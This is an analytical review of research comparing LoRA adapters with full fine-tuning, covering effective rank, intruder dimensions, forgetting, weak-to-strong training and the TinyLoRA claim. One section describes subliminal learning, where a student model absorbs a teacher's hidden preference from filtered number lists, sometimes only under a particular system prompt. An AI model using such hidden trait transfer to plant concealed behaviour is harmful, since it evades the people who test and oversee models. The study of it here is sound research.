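A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so its failure must come from how it was trained. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and one value of α for all ranks, and they note that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which performance collapses. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate on the same base model and did not see a collapse at rank 128. The results of a rank sweep at a single learning rate may therefore reflect the learning rate as much as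 the adapter size.

Rank 1's two-point lead over full fine-tuning means little, because full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

Kazakov and Javat also measured how many directions each adapter really used. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces of different strengths, called singular values. If pᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value as a share of the total of the squares, the effective rank is

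exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank is 10 for a matrix with ten equally strong directions and close to 1 for a matrix dominated by one direction. The adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256 had average effective ranks of 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0, so raising the rank 32-fold increased the effective rank less than fourfold. The rank that a paper reports is an upper limit, and the learned update may have a much lower effective rank.

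### Same number of parameters, different placement

On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers (250 million parameters) with a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers (240 million). The MLP adapter learned clearly better, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further improvement. Attention-only adapters also did worse on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning. They had enough capacity for both, so something else must have limited them.

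Thinking Machines offer a possible explanation. Early in fine-tuning, the more two examples' gradients point the same way, the more a training step on one changes the model's prediction on the other. The layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to this overlap, and in these models those are the MLP layers. An adapter therefore starts out learning much as full fine-tuning does if it covers every layer, but not if it leaves out the MLP layers.

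An adapter's placement also affects how much it stores. In the small model that Tan and colleagues used, MLP adapters stored 51% more information per parameter than attention adapters of nearly the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter 0.53. The gap on Qwen may be partly a tuning problem, since the attention adapter stored nothing when Tan and colleagues tripled the learning rate. Prompt tuning stored about a sixteenth as much as LoRA adapters of similar size.

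A parameter count alone therefore doesn't define a restriction. An evaluator whose attention-only adapter falls short of full fine-tuning can't conclude that the task needs a large change to the model, because an adapter of the same size in the MLP layers might have succeeded. Attention-only adapters were the usual choice for years after Hu and colleagues recommended them in 2021. Parameter count doesn't determine rank either. QuanTA, one of the methods that Kazakov and Javat tested, builds its update from small blocks of numbers. It can approximate a full-rank change to every matrix it adapts with 7.7 million parameters in total, fewer than a rank-4 LoRA adapter has on the same model.

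### The same small adapter on different models

Some of the strongest results for rank-1 adapters come from large models. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They compared a rank-1 adapter on every layer with full fine-tuning, using two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

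| Test | Original model, % | Rank-1 adapter, % | Full fine-tuning, % | Recovered gap | Questions gained, adapter and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% | 8 and 11 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% | 38 and 44 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% | 18 and 20 |

The adapter recovers much of full fine-tuning's gain but doesn't match it, since it falls short by more than 5% of that gain on every test. The percentages are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If full fine-tuning had solved one more AIME problem, the adapter would have recovered 67% of the gain there, and with one fewer, 80%.

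Ward and colleagues describe the reasoning ability as elicited, but the adapter's size does little to support this. The adapter has under 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but that is still up to about 10 million, enough to store nearly 20 million bits at two bits each. The training data has about 10 million tokens. Thinking Machines give one bit per token as a typical loss for language-model data, so memorizing the whole dataset would take about 10 million bits. Five passes over the data are far too few to fill the adapter, but it had enough capacity for whatever the model could learn from the solutions.

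Each part of a rank-1 adapter responds to a single direction, so Ward and colleagues could record what activates it. Some parts respond to mathematical symbols or to words such as "Wait" that mark a change of mind. This fits the idea that the adapter triggers reasoning habits the model already had. However, their attempts to steer the model with these directions were inconclusive.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* provides better evidence, because it compares models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on only 29 of R1's solutions recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions had small or negative gains, even though their validation loss improved. This difference must come from the frozen weights rather than the number of trained weights, because a rank-1 adapter also produced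 substantial gains at 32 billion parameters, and it has far fewer parameters than the whole 7-billion-parameter model.

The paper concludes that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. The tiny dataset is stronger evidence for this than the tiny adapter, because 29 solutions contain limited information. If they are as long as those in the larger dataset, they total about 290,000 tokens. Larger models may instead be better at learning from a few examples. The frozen weights would still explain the difference, but by supplying an ability to learn the skill quickly rather than the skill itself.

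Kazakov and Javat found an even sharper difference between models of the same size. On the problems where Qwen3-8B reached 79% with LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B got no higher than 2.7% and Apertus-8B no higher than 2.3%. They suggest that the cause may be the amount of training data, which Qwen's developers report as about 36 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for the other two. The models also differ in architecture and training data mix, and Qwen's extra mathematics data could be just as important. Kazakov and Javat did not try full fine-tuning on Llama or Apertus, so the failures don't show that the adapters were too small. Llama learned well from rewards on the easier MATH problems, so it may have solved too few of the harder ones to get a useful signal.

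### The rank of full fine-tuning's weight change

If full fine-tuning changes a model in thousands of independent directions, a low-rank adapter may seem unable to do the same job. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights of Llama-2-7B from its weights after continued pretraining on code, and counted how many rank-1 components accounted for 90% of the change, measured by the squares of the singular values. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. It rose with further training and was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

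They offer this as a possible reason why LoRA fell behind in that experiment, and they may be right. But nothing in full fine-tuning keeps the rank low. It can change every weight at every step, and the measured rank reflects all of those changes, whether or not they help. Biderman and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of singular values. They also acknowledge that there may be a low-rank solution that full fine-tuning does not usually find.

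A made-up case shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose that training makes one useful rank-1 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and also shifts every weight by a small random amount. If the useful piece is five times as strong as the strongest of the 4,096 noise pieces, it still makes up only 2.4% of the total change. It then takes more than 2,000 pieces to account for 90% of the change, although one would have been enough for the task.

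Something similar seems to happen in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, but that the change to almost every matrix has nearly full rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models trained with full-parameter reinforcement learning and kept only the strongest rank-1 component of the change to each matrix, scaled up to the size of the whole change. These models scored on average about 99% as high as the fully trained ones. That is a ratio of scores, so the share of the gain that they kept is smaller. If training had raised a model's score from 60 to 80, a score of 79.2 would be 99% of the final score but 96% of the gain.

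Cutting down the update in the same way did not work for models trained on worked solutions, which needed many more pieces. Yet Ward and colleagues recovered most of the gain from such solutions with an adapter that had rank 1 from the start. Training at a restricted rank can find a solution that fits that rank, whereas cutting down a finished update can only keep part of the solution that full fine-tuning found. The rank needed for a task should therefore be established by training adapters of different ranks, each with its own learning rate. Even if a low rank is enough, the adapter may still have millions of parameters in which to store information the model lacked.

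## Equal scores on familiar tests and different behaviour elsewhere

Most reported matches between LoRA and full fine-tuning come from test questions from the same source as the training data. Such a match shows that the two models answer about the same number of familiar questions correctly. Their weights and their behaviour on anything else may still differ greatly. Other tests are needed to support an argument about what the model knew before training, and some of the usual ones have little to do with prior knowledge.

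### Four kinds of test

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on multiple-choice questions from one country's medical exams.

| Test | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Unused questions from the same exams | Whether the model learned more than the training answers |
| A shifted source | Another country's exams | Whether the skill depends on quirks of the training source |
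| Unrelated older abilities | Completing everyday sentences | What training damaged |
| Transfer | Finding the mistake in a case history that turns on the same medical facts | Whether the model can use the knowledge in a form it did not practise |

The transfer test is most directly relevant to whether the model had the knowledge before training. If the model already knew the medicine and training brought it out, performance should usually improve in other formats too, whereas if training taught only a way of picking exam answers, the gain should be limited to the exam format. Neither result is conclusive, because training can teach a skill general enough to transfer, and it can also bring out old knowledge in only one format. Researchers therefore also need to test the original model on the transfer task, using the best prompt they can find.

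New test items can also reveal what a model knew before fine-tuning, when that knowledge consists of separate facts. If no fine-tuning example mentions a drug's side effect and the fine-tuned model names it, the fact almost certainly came from pretraining. The same inference fails for a procedure such as long division, because a model can learn it from the fine-tuning problems and apply it to new ones.

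Testing on data from a different source than the training data mainly shows how far a match extends. The safety classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on familiar prompts but trailed it by 8 to 23 points on adversarial ones. Tests of older abilities measure how much training weakened them, not whether the model already had the new skill before training.

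Sometimes, though, fine-tuning improves an unrelated ability, which can be good evidence of elicitation. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 58.3% to 77.5%. Adapters trained on GSM8K itself reached only 66.9% to 75.0%. Medical questions can hardly have taught the model school mathematics, so its original score must have understated its ability. The answer format is a likely reason. The original model scored 11.3% on the medical questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and training on GSM8K raised that to 26.6%.

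Rathore and colleagues report these cross-task scores only for LoRA and the original model. They also compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on familiar questions. With Llama, LoRA scored about four points higher on a general-knowledge test, but both methods used the same learning rate.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, subtitled "An Illusion of Equivalence", compared the weights of models that score alike. Each of the rank-1 pieces that make up a weight matrix responds to one input direction and produces output in one output direction. Fine-tuning changes the matrix, so the new matrix has its own set of pieces. Shuttleworth and colleagues look for new ones as follows:

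1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix into their pieces.
2. Take the ten strongest pieces of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare the output direction of each with every output direction in the original matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. If even the closest original direction has a similarity below a threshold ε, count the piece as an intruder dimension.

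They summed the counts over all the matrices in a model and repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with more than ten pieces.

An intruder dimension can lie within the space that the original directions span, as a new combination of thousands of them. In n dimensions, an equal mixture of n perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.016 when n is 4,096.

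The main experiments used RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, with adapters of rank 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 on every linear layer except the embeddings. In QQP the model judges whether two questions are duplicates, and in FEVER it judges whether a claim is true. SIQA and WinoGrande test common sense. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the ranks.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
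|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.45 | 86.77 | 87.04 | 87.19 |
| SST-2 | 94.38 | 94.15 | 94.72 | 94.72 |
| QQP | 91.52 | 90.42 | 90.93 | 90.61 |
| FEVER | 68.92 | 68.70 | 69.28 | 68.64 |
| SIQA | 64.99 | 64.18 | 66.07 | 61.67 |
| WinoGrande | 65.82 | 62.75 | 63.46 | 62.12 |

Shuttleworth and colleagues call these accuracies equivalent but set no margin for equivalence. The adapters in the table are within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning on MNLI, SST-2 and FEVER. On WinoGrande they trail by 2.4 to 3.7 points, so the claim of equivalence is weaker there.

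The fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions among their ten strongest pieces, while RoBERTa adapters of rank 16 or lower consistently had them. Shuttleworth and colleagues also examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. They found intruder dimensions in adapters up to rank 256, but none in a rank-2048 mathematics adapter. Four variants of LoRA also produced them, and changing the seed made almost no difference. On code, the difference from full fine-tuning largely disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the strongest pieces. *VeFA* (2025) reports intruder dimensions on similar language tasks with RoBERTa-large, and adds that a layer with few of them can still have a large intruding update, so the count alone can mislead.

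### Forgetting after one task and after six

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by RoBERTa's loss on a sample of its pretraining text and by Llama's average score on three tests of common sense and science. They call this out-of-distribution generalization, but in the table above it counts as a test of older abilities. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the task equally well. Full fine-tuning forgot more despite having almost no intruders, so intruders cannot be the only cause of forgetting.

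Among LoRA models, however, those with more intruder dimensions tended to show more forgetting. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97 when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates, and 0.59 across the Llama-2-7B models. The number of intruder dimensions was not significantly related to task accuracy.

They then tested for causation by changing the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. If the intruder has strength σ, output direction u and input direction v, the edited matrix is

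W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW the change from training. Setting λ to 1 leaves the model alone, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives some of the mildest and harshest results, as percentages of the unedited model's accuracy and of the forgetting that training had caused.

| Model, task and rank | λ | Change in accuracy | Reduction in forgetting |
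|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP, rank 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 8 | 0.7 | −0.2% | 14.5% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA, rank 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA, rank 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | 46.5% |

Weakening a neighbouring pretrained direction instead of an intruder made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come from shrinking just any strong direction. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of LoRA's forgetting. But the low-rank adapters lost a lot of accuracy when their intruders were weakened almost to nothing, so these directions also contribute to task performance.

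LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI, QQP, SST-2, SIQA, WinoGrande and FEVER in turn. For LoRA, they merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one. They then tested the model on every task, first retraining only that task's final classification layer, so the scores show whether the rest of the model still held usable features for the older tasks. The two methods scored alike on MNLI at the start, but LoRA then lost its earlier tasks faster at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each new adapter had also added its own intruder dimensions, which are high-ranking singular vectors of the updated weights that differ from those of the pretrained weights.

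Two models that match on MNLI can differ in how well their performance holds up in the next round of training. Developers have good reason to care about this difference, but it does not show which model could do the task beforehand.

### How much the learning rate explains

In the RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the rank. They set α to twice the rank and kept α times the learning rate at 0.0024, so the rank-1 adapter trained at 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the rank-64 adapter at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, 64 times lower. Under the theory of Chen, Villar and Hayou, the rate should be only eight times lower with this scaling. The lower learning rates may explain some of the decline in intruder dimensions at high rank and some of the high-rank adapters' better retention of earlier tasks in sequential training.

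A second set of runs supports this suspicion. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders. High-rank adapters also forgot much more than they had with α at twice the rank, although task accuracy was similar. In the learning-rate sweep on MNLI, higher rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore forgets less than full fine-tuning only in some settings.

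In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the singular values of the original matrix to predict how strong a rank-1 addition must be to become an intruder, a new leading direction separate from the matrix's existing ones. Weaker additions blend into the existing directions. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the layers they scanned. Using an adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers is equally accurate, but requires measuring the thresholds first.

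With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama models, and none in OLMo-2. Lowering Mistral's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴ had a large effect.

| Mistral-7B, rank 256 | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers past the threshold | 91% | 27% |
| Rise in perplexity on general text | 4.71 | 1.12 |
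| GSM8K accuracy | 64.6% | 68.8% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so by this measure the lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the forgetting. The GSM8K scores come from 500 problems, and the difference is within sampling noise, so the lower rate probably didn't hurt performance on the task. On Qwen, where few layers had intruders, halving the rate changed little. Much of LoRA's apparent behaviour on Mistral therefore came from one particular learning rate.

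The learning rate does not explain why full fine-tuning has almost no intruders. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and found that each update was spread over about 350 to 385 directions. The strongest new component of each update was 100 to 200 times too weak to produce an intruder. LoRA puts a comparable amount of change into at most r directions. In an experiment with artificial updates of equal total size, an update concentrated in a single random direction produced intruders in every matrix tested, while one spread over 16 directions had to be made three times as strong to produce them.

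They also compared layers above and below the threshold, changing both groups by the same total amount. On Mistral, changing the layers above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while changing those below raised it to 39. On Qwen and Llama, the damage from changing the two groups differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Intruders seem to cause most of the forgetting in a fragile model but matter much less in a robust one.

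### A preference hidden in number sequences

A small adapter can even change unrelated behaviour more than full fine-tuning does. In subliminal learning, researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher and is not given the prompt about cats, but it may still start naming the cat as its favourite animal.

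*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a separate learning-rate sweep for every rank. The effect then fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, with no peak at middling ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences, the rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%.

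Feng and colleagues also argue that the effect is not specific to LoRA. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 adapter barely picked up the preference, but adding a penalty on large weights made the preference about as strong as in a rank-8 adapter. Full fine-tuning could also pick it up, given far more data. They suggest that any constraint that favours simpler solutions strengthens the effect. Because they chose each learning rate by how strongly the student showed the preference, the students may not have predicted the numbers equally well, so this is not a strict comparison of matched models. The results still undermine the assumption that training fewer parameters changes behaviour less.

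Tests beyond the familiar ones can still miss a change in behaviour that shows up clearly only with some prompts. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 student to prefer wolves under a system prompt that named it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under that prompt and in 13% with an empty system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer a one-word question about their favourite animal with "Qwen", the name of the model, yet mention the animal they were trained to prefer in ordinary stories.

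### New directions for word senses

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of choosing a word's meaning from its sentence, such as whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) used this task to study whether LoRA creates new discriminative directions or reshapes old ones. These are directions in the model's internal activations along which different answers separate. They found new directions, concentrated in the middle layers and at the words that matter most for the task. The adapted models did well on text from the training domain but transferred poorly to other domains.

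This is evidence against treating every successful adapter as elicitation. If LoRA had only amplified a signal the model already had, the separating direction should have existed before training, as Hu and colleagues suggested for the directions they measured in GPT-3. Here the adapter appears to have learned part of the solution. If it had only given the model access to general knowledge of word meanings, it should have helped in other domains too.

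But a new direction is not necessarily new knowledge. A pretrained model almost certainly represents money and rivers differently, and the adapter may have combined existing features into a signal that the output layer could use. Given this experiment, a defender of elicitation can still argue that the features were already present, but not that the direction separating the answers was.

The poor transfer also depended partly on the set-up. Wang and colleagues concentrated the adapter's capacity in the layers they had identified, encouraged its ranks to differ from one another and slightly recalibrated the answer tokens, and performance improved both inside and outside the training domain with the same training budget. One adapter's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the general knowledge.

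### Weak labels and true labels

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student trains on answers from a weaker model, the supervisor. Two methods can therefore match on agreement (the share of test questions on which the student gives the supervisor's answer) or on accuracy (the share on which it gives the true answer). Training rewards agreement, but the purpose of the experiment is to raise accuracy.

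Suppose that the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The student departs from it on x of the questions it got right and on y of those it got wrong. Then

agreement = 100 − x − y

accuracy = 70 − x + y

The table shows four students with the same agreement. The recovered gap assumes that a model trained on true labels scores 90.

| x | y | Agreement | Accuracy | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
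| 0 | 20 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 15 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% | 50% | −100% |

A student trained with an adapter and a fully fine-tuned student could agree with the weak labels equally often, while one recovers the whole performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, and the other recovers none of it. The questions the supervisor got wrong are the most informative about a student's prior knowledge, because a student that answers them correctly cannot have copied the supervisor's answer. It may still have worked out the rule from the supervisor's correct labels.

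Burns and colleagues found that a student's agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that the student was copying some of the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, using the true labels to decide when to stop training recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the weak labels. True labels would not be available in the situation the experiment imitates, so a fair comparison has to use weak labels to choose checkpoints and learning rates. That may favour the method that imitates the supervisor better.

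*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar overfitting in mathematics across three families of models, and attributes it to the strong model's ability to fit wrong labels. Training too much on the teacher's labels can also make the student forget a hard skill it knows from pretraining, according to a theoretical model in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), where the student learns an easier, specialized skill from the teacher.

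LoRA might resist both problems by changing less. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) proves that a rank-r adapter on a d × k matrix cannot fit every possible set of labels once there are more than r(d + k − r) examples. For rank 8 and a width of 4,096, the limit is about 65,000 examples for a single matrix. Adapters on 200 such matrices would have some 13 million degrees of freedom by the same count, so the limit would hardly stop them from memorizing tens of thousands of weak labels.

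*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that parameter-efficient methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning when 20–60% of the labels were wrong. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites evidence that the limited capacity of these methods also hinders learning from correct labels. The robustness may not extend to labels produced by a weak model, because its errors are often systematic. If the weak model always rates long answers highly, a small adapter could learn that pattern as easily as the real task, and perhaps more easily.

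Few experiments have compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same weak labels. The research group EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, selecting checkpoints by weak labels and testing on true ones. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Several changes to the training did not consistently help, and EleutherAI suggests that the basic method may already elicit nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. Every version of the student used rank-8 LoRA, so a fully fine-tuned student would have been a useful check on this explanation.

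*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) also trained with LoRA. In one pairing, the weak model scored 89.4% on a test of everyday reasoning and the strong model trained on true labels (the ceiling) scored 89.1%, so there was no gap to recover. On GSM8K, the weak model scored 11.6% and the ceiling scored 12.6%. A poorly trained ceiling inflates the share of the gap that a student recovers, so an experiment comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning should train a ceiling with each method, measure both students against the better ceiling, and separately report the students' accuracy on the supervisor's mistakes.

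## Thirteen parameters: one claim checked against each confound

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, which Morris and colleagues at Meta and two universities posted in February 2026, makes an extreme claim about how small an adapter can be and still suffice. By training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, they raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 26 bytes, too few to hold even one worked solution. Unlike most adapters in earlier comparisons, this one did not have room for everything the training data could teach. If the gain is real, the mathematical knowledge behind it almost certainly came from the frozen model.

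### How TinyLoRA works

TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced, takes the r strongest of the rank-1 pieces that make up a weight matrix W. It puts their output directions in a matrix U, their strengths in Σ and their input directions in V. It then changes W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed r × r matrix of random numbers, with r = 2 in the main experiments, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Multiplying by Vᵀ gives the input's components along the two strongest input directions, the sum in brackets mixes those components, and UΣ maps the result onto the two strongest output directions. The adapter can therefore only rescale and mix signals that the original weight matrix already carries strongly, whereas ordinary LoRA can learn new directions.

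Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices to adapt, seven in each of 28 layers. TinyLoRA has 196 parameters if it trains one number per matrix. It can use fewer by sharing each number among several matrices, about 15 in the 13-parameter case. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same matrices has about 2.5 million parameters.

### The reported gains

Morris and colleagues first trained on GSM8K itself, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training on written solutions.

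| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning, % | Supervised training, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

The paper reports that 120 parameters recovered 95% of full fine-tuning's gain, which implies a score of about 96% for full fine-tuning. On that estimate, the 13-parameter adapter recovered about 75% of the gain.

They also trained on harder problems from MATH and tested on six sets of mathematics problems. The recovered gaps below are calculated from their average scores.

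| Model, as they label it | Start | Full fine-tuning | Trained parameters | Adapter | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | | | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | | | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | | | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 59.5 | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | | | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
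| | | | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |

If a match means falling short by no more than 5% of full fine-tuning's gain, only the 100,352-parameter adapter on the 7B Instruct model qualifies, and the table has no confidence intervals to confirm it. The 13-parameter adapter is five points short of full fine-tuning. An adapter with 196 parameters recovers 87% of full fine-tuning's gain on one 7B model and 29% on another, so the number of parameters needed depends on the model as well as the task.

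The averages also give small tests heavy weight. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, yet each counts as much as GSM8K, which has 1,319. These two small tests account for almost two thirds of the 13-parameter adapter's average gain. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, the adapter recovered only 11% of the gap.

### Two starting scores for one model

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the six-test table. Training 13 parameters raises the score to about 91% in the first experiment and 92% in the table, so the gain is 15 points or 3.6 points, depending on which starting score is used.

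Morris and colleagues took the table's starting and full fine-tuning scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That paper reports the same scores on all six tests for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, which has only been pretrained. The Instruct version has been trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Either the table labels the wrong model, or it compares adapters on the Instruct model with starting and full fine-tuning scores from the base model.

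*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested both the base and Instruct models without further training. The Instruct model scored 91.7 on GSM8K and 75.4 on MATH-500, while the 13-parameter adapter scored 91.8 and 74.6. Across all six tests, the Instruct model averaged 51.4 and the adapter 50.1. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and used their own grader, but their average for the base model, 40.6, is very close to the 40.3 in the table. If the adapters were applied to the Instruct model, the 13 parameters may have added nothing on these tests.

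The 76% is harder to explain. Morris and colleagues also describe a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that gained over ten points to reach 70% on GSM8K. It must have started below 60%, but the table lists its starting score as 76.0. Both model sizes started at least 12 points lower in the GSM8K experiments than in the table. The prompt, the strictness of the exact-match scorer or the method of choosing output words could each have caused the gap, and Morris and colleagues do not say which.

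A different decoding method can account for a gap of that size. In greedy decoding, a model always takes the most probable next token, while in sampling it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the untrained base model scored 88.0 on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 64.9 with sampling. Training 16 parameters added 14.8 points to the sampled score and 0.7 to the greedy one. With sampling, the trained model still scored lower than the untrained model did with greedy decoding. Training here mostly made the model more likely to give answers that it already ranked first.

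Zeng and colleagues decoded their untrained models greedily and sampled from their trained ones, so even their own before-and-after comparison mixes two decoding methods. The next table shows how much the recovered gap depends on the starting score. Only that score changes, while the adapter averages and the full fine-tuning average of 55.2 stay fixed.

| Untrained model | Average | Gap recovered by 13 parameters | By 196 |
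|---|---|---|---|
| Base, sampled (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 28.1 | 81% | 93% |
| Base, greedy (Zeng and colleagues) | 40.3 | 66% | 87% |
| Instruct, greedy (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 51.4 | −34% | 47% |

### Learning rates and the borrowed baseline

Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for every adapter size and averaged each result over three seeds, which is more thorough than the tuning in most papers. Their highest rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, and they do not report which rate worked best at each size, so the smallest adapters may have needed a higher rate than any they tried.

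They also name no separate data for choosing the learning rate, and GSM8K comes with only a training set and a test set, so they probably chose the rate on the same questions that gave the final score. The bias should be small. If all seven rates were equally good and the three-seed averages had a standard deviation of half a point, picking the best would add about 0.7 points. That could not produce a 15-point gain, but it could change which of two neighbouring adapter sizes scores higher. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, avoided the problem by choosing rates on separate validation questions with two seeds and running their main experiments with eight others.

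Kulkarni and colleagues encountered this selection effect when they searched for good values of one to four TinyLoRA parameters. They tried several hundred candidates and scored each on 256 problems. On the Instruct model with four parameters, the chosen candidate had an estimated gain of 2.3 points on the training problems but scored a point lower than the untrained model on MATH-500.

The full fine-tuning baseline had no such sweep. Zeng and colleagues used the same settings for all ten of their models, so a better-tuned baseline might have scored higher, which would have lowered every reported share of the gap recovered. Their AIME score of 20.0 also comes from a single run. The average over 32 runs was 15.6, slightly below the 16.0 that Morris and colleagues report for 13 parameters. The training budgets were similar because Morris and colleagues copied most of the other settings.

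### Why supervised training needs more parameters

With 13 parameters, supervised training gained 7 points and reinforcement learning gained 15. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

They attribute this to what the adapter has to learn under each method. Supervised training rewards the model for predicting every token of a written solution, including the author's phrasing and layout. Nothing in the data marks which tokens matter for getting the answer right, so a tiny adapter uses its few parameters to fit all of them. In reinforcement learning, the only new information is whether each of the model's own solutions was correct. Features unrelated to correctness appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel over many samples.

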